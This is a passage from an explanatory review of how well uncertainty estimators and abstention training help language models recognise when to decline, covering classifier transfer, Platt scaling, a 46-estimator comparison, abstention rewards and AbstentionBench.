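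Harder questions explain much of the change. Judging by the figures, the classifier accepted (scored above 0.5) about 17% of wrong answers on the original datasets. If it had continued to accept 76% of correct answers and 17% of wrong ones, the accuracy of accepted answers would still have fallen to about 89%, close to the actual 88%, because the model made more mistakes. The classifier itself got worse mainly by rejecting more correct answers.

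A model may get only 5% of questions about recent news right. With the same acceptance rates, only about 19% of the accepted answers would then be correct.

A tester can correct the level of confidence by grading some of the new answers and applying *Platt scaling*, which fits a two-parameter curve that converts old scores into new ones. On the original datasets, this reduced the classifier's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006. Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so it cannot help an estimator that ranks them badly.

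All six outside datasets supply a passage, so the classifier mostly had to detect misreadings rather than missing knowledge. Only 164 of the original test questions came without a passage, and on those the classifier's AUROC was 0.62 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.70). The study is therefore good evidence about transfer between reading tests but weak evidence about transfer to recent news.

### No estimator works best everywhere

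A tester who doesn't want to train an uncertainty estimator can choose from dozens of existing ones, but a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 estimators on four tasks. Three came from HalluLens: short questions from Wikipedia, long answers on Wikipedia topics, and requests about invented things. The fourth, RAGTruth, tests whether a reply stays faithful to a supplied text.

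The researchers ranked the estimators by AUROC for each task and model, then compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of estimator pairs that both rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

The rankings of the estimators barely agreed across tasks for the same model, with an average $\tau$ of only 0.09 to 0.13. An estimator that beat another on one task had only about a 55% chance of beating it on a different task. The rankings agreed better across models on the same task, with an average $\tau$ of 0.66 for the short questions and 0.71 for the long answers, but only 0.30 for invented things.

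Estimators that measure how far a model's internal state lies from a set of reference examples were among the least useful. One of them, Mahalanobis distance, was among the worst five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. These estimators are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs or replies, but a model can give a wrong answer even when neither is unusual for it.

On RAGTruth, the length of a reply predicted errors surprisingly well. For Llama-2-13B, the number of words and word pieces in a reply gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 estimators. Longer replies had more room for errors. Among replies of similar length, the count was barely better than chance, so testers should always compare an estimator with this baseline.

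Agnimo and colleagues chose the three models, all from 2023, because RAGTruth had human annotations of their replies. The estimators might rank differently on newer models. The practical lesson is to choose an estimator using graded answers of the same kind as those in the test.

### Learning to abstain from mathematics

Developers can also train models directly to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate reward $c$ for saying "I don't know". If the model has a probability $p_S$ of answering correctly and $p_F$ of abstaining, its average reward is $p_S+c\,p_F$. A model that maximises this reward should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $c$.

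In practice, training on this reward can go badly wrong. Once a model abstains almost every time, it makes so few attempts that the training signal nearly disappears. With $c=0.4$, a 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up declining every training problem. The researchers therefore maximised a different quantity, where $p_E$ is the probability of a wrong answer:

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

The first term falls without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, so the model always has a strong incentive to solve some problems. With this change, the same model solved 21% of the training problems and declined 58%.

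The researchers trained a larger version on mathematics problems at five levels of caution, each set by its own instruction in the prompt. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, moving from the least to the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

They then tested it on *AbstentionBench*, whose questions are mostly not about mathematics. The model's average F1 score rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, while a comparable model without this training scored 0.590. Declining every question would score roughly 0.62, only a little below the best setting. The cautious instruction may also explain part of the gain, since *AbstentionBench* had found that a prompt describing when to abstain worked without any training.

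When told to be careful, the model abstained more on unfamiliar kinds of question, so the instruction clearly carried over. There is much weaker evidence that the model's judgement of which questions to decline also carried over.

### Would the results survive matched wording?

The studies use "unfamiliar" in different senses, and some of the better results could have come from a model or estimator reacting to the questions' wording.

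| Study | What was unfamiliar | Encouraging result | Discouraging result | With matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AbstentionBench* | Facts, in the stale questions only | Models recognised questions nobody can answer | Two reasoning models abstained much less | The drop should remain, since each pair of models saw the same questions |
| AA-Omniscience | Facts the model could not recall | Two Gemini models rarely guessed | Two rivals guessed on at least half of their misses | Probably similar, though obscure subjects may be a cue |
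| Kapoor and colleagues | Questions new to the estimator | It worked on new subjects and formats | A simple probe did not carry over to open questions | Likely for new subjects, doubtful for SelfAware |
| Yang and colleagues | Questions new to the probe, and many facts | Trivia probes lowered their confidence on SimpleQA | Mathematics probes were almost certain of wrong answers | Unknown, since the datasets differ in style |
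| Alves and Vermeersch | Questions new to the classifier | Ranking declined only slightly | Far fewer answers passed at 95% accuracy | Likely, since the classifier ranked answers within each dataset |
| Agnimo and colleagues | Facts, in the HalluLens tasks | Many estimators beat chance on short questions | The best estimator changed with the task | Likely for short questions, but length matters on RAGTruth |
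| *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* | Kinds of question new to the training | Cautious instructions worked outside mathematics | The best score barely beat declining everything | Unknown without results for each dataset |

Alves and Vermeersch also trained classifiers on only the text of the passage, question and answer. The classifier that used the model's internal state had an AUROC 0.08 higher than these on the original datasets and 0.09 higher on the outside ones. This further supports their result, because if that classifier had relied only on cues in the text, the text-only classifiers should have been able to learn them too.

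SelfAware is the weakest evidence in the table, because an estimator can recognise its unanswerable questions by their wording.

*AbstentionBench* can help testers check whether a model has learned to detect missing information or just to recognize the wording of unanswerable questions. In KUQ, one of its datasets, the wording alone shows which questions are unanswerable. In MuSiQue, another of its datasets, only the supporting passages differ between answerable and unanswerable questions. If training makes a model better at deciding when to abstain on KUQ but not on MuSiQue, it has probably learned how unanswerable questions are worded. An improvement on MuSiQue would mean that the model had detected the missing information.
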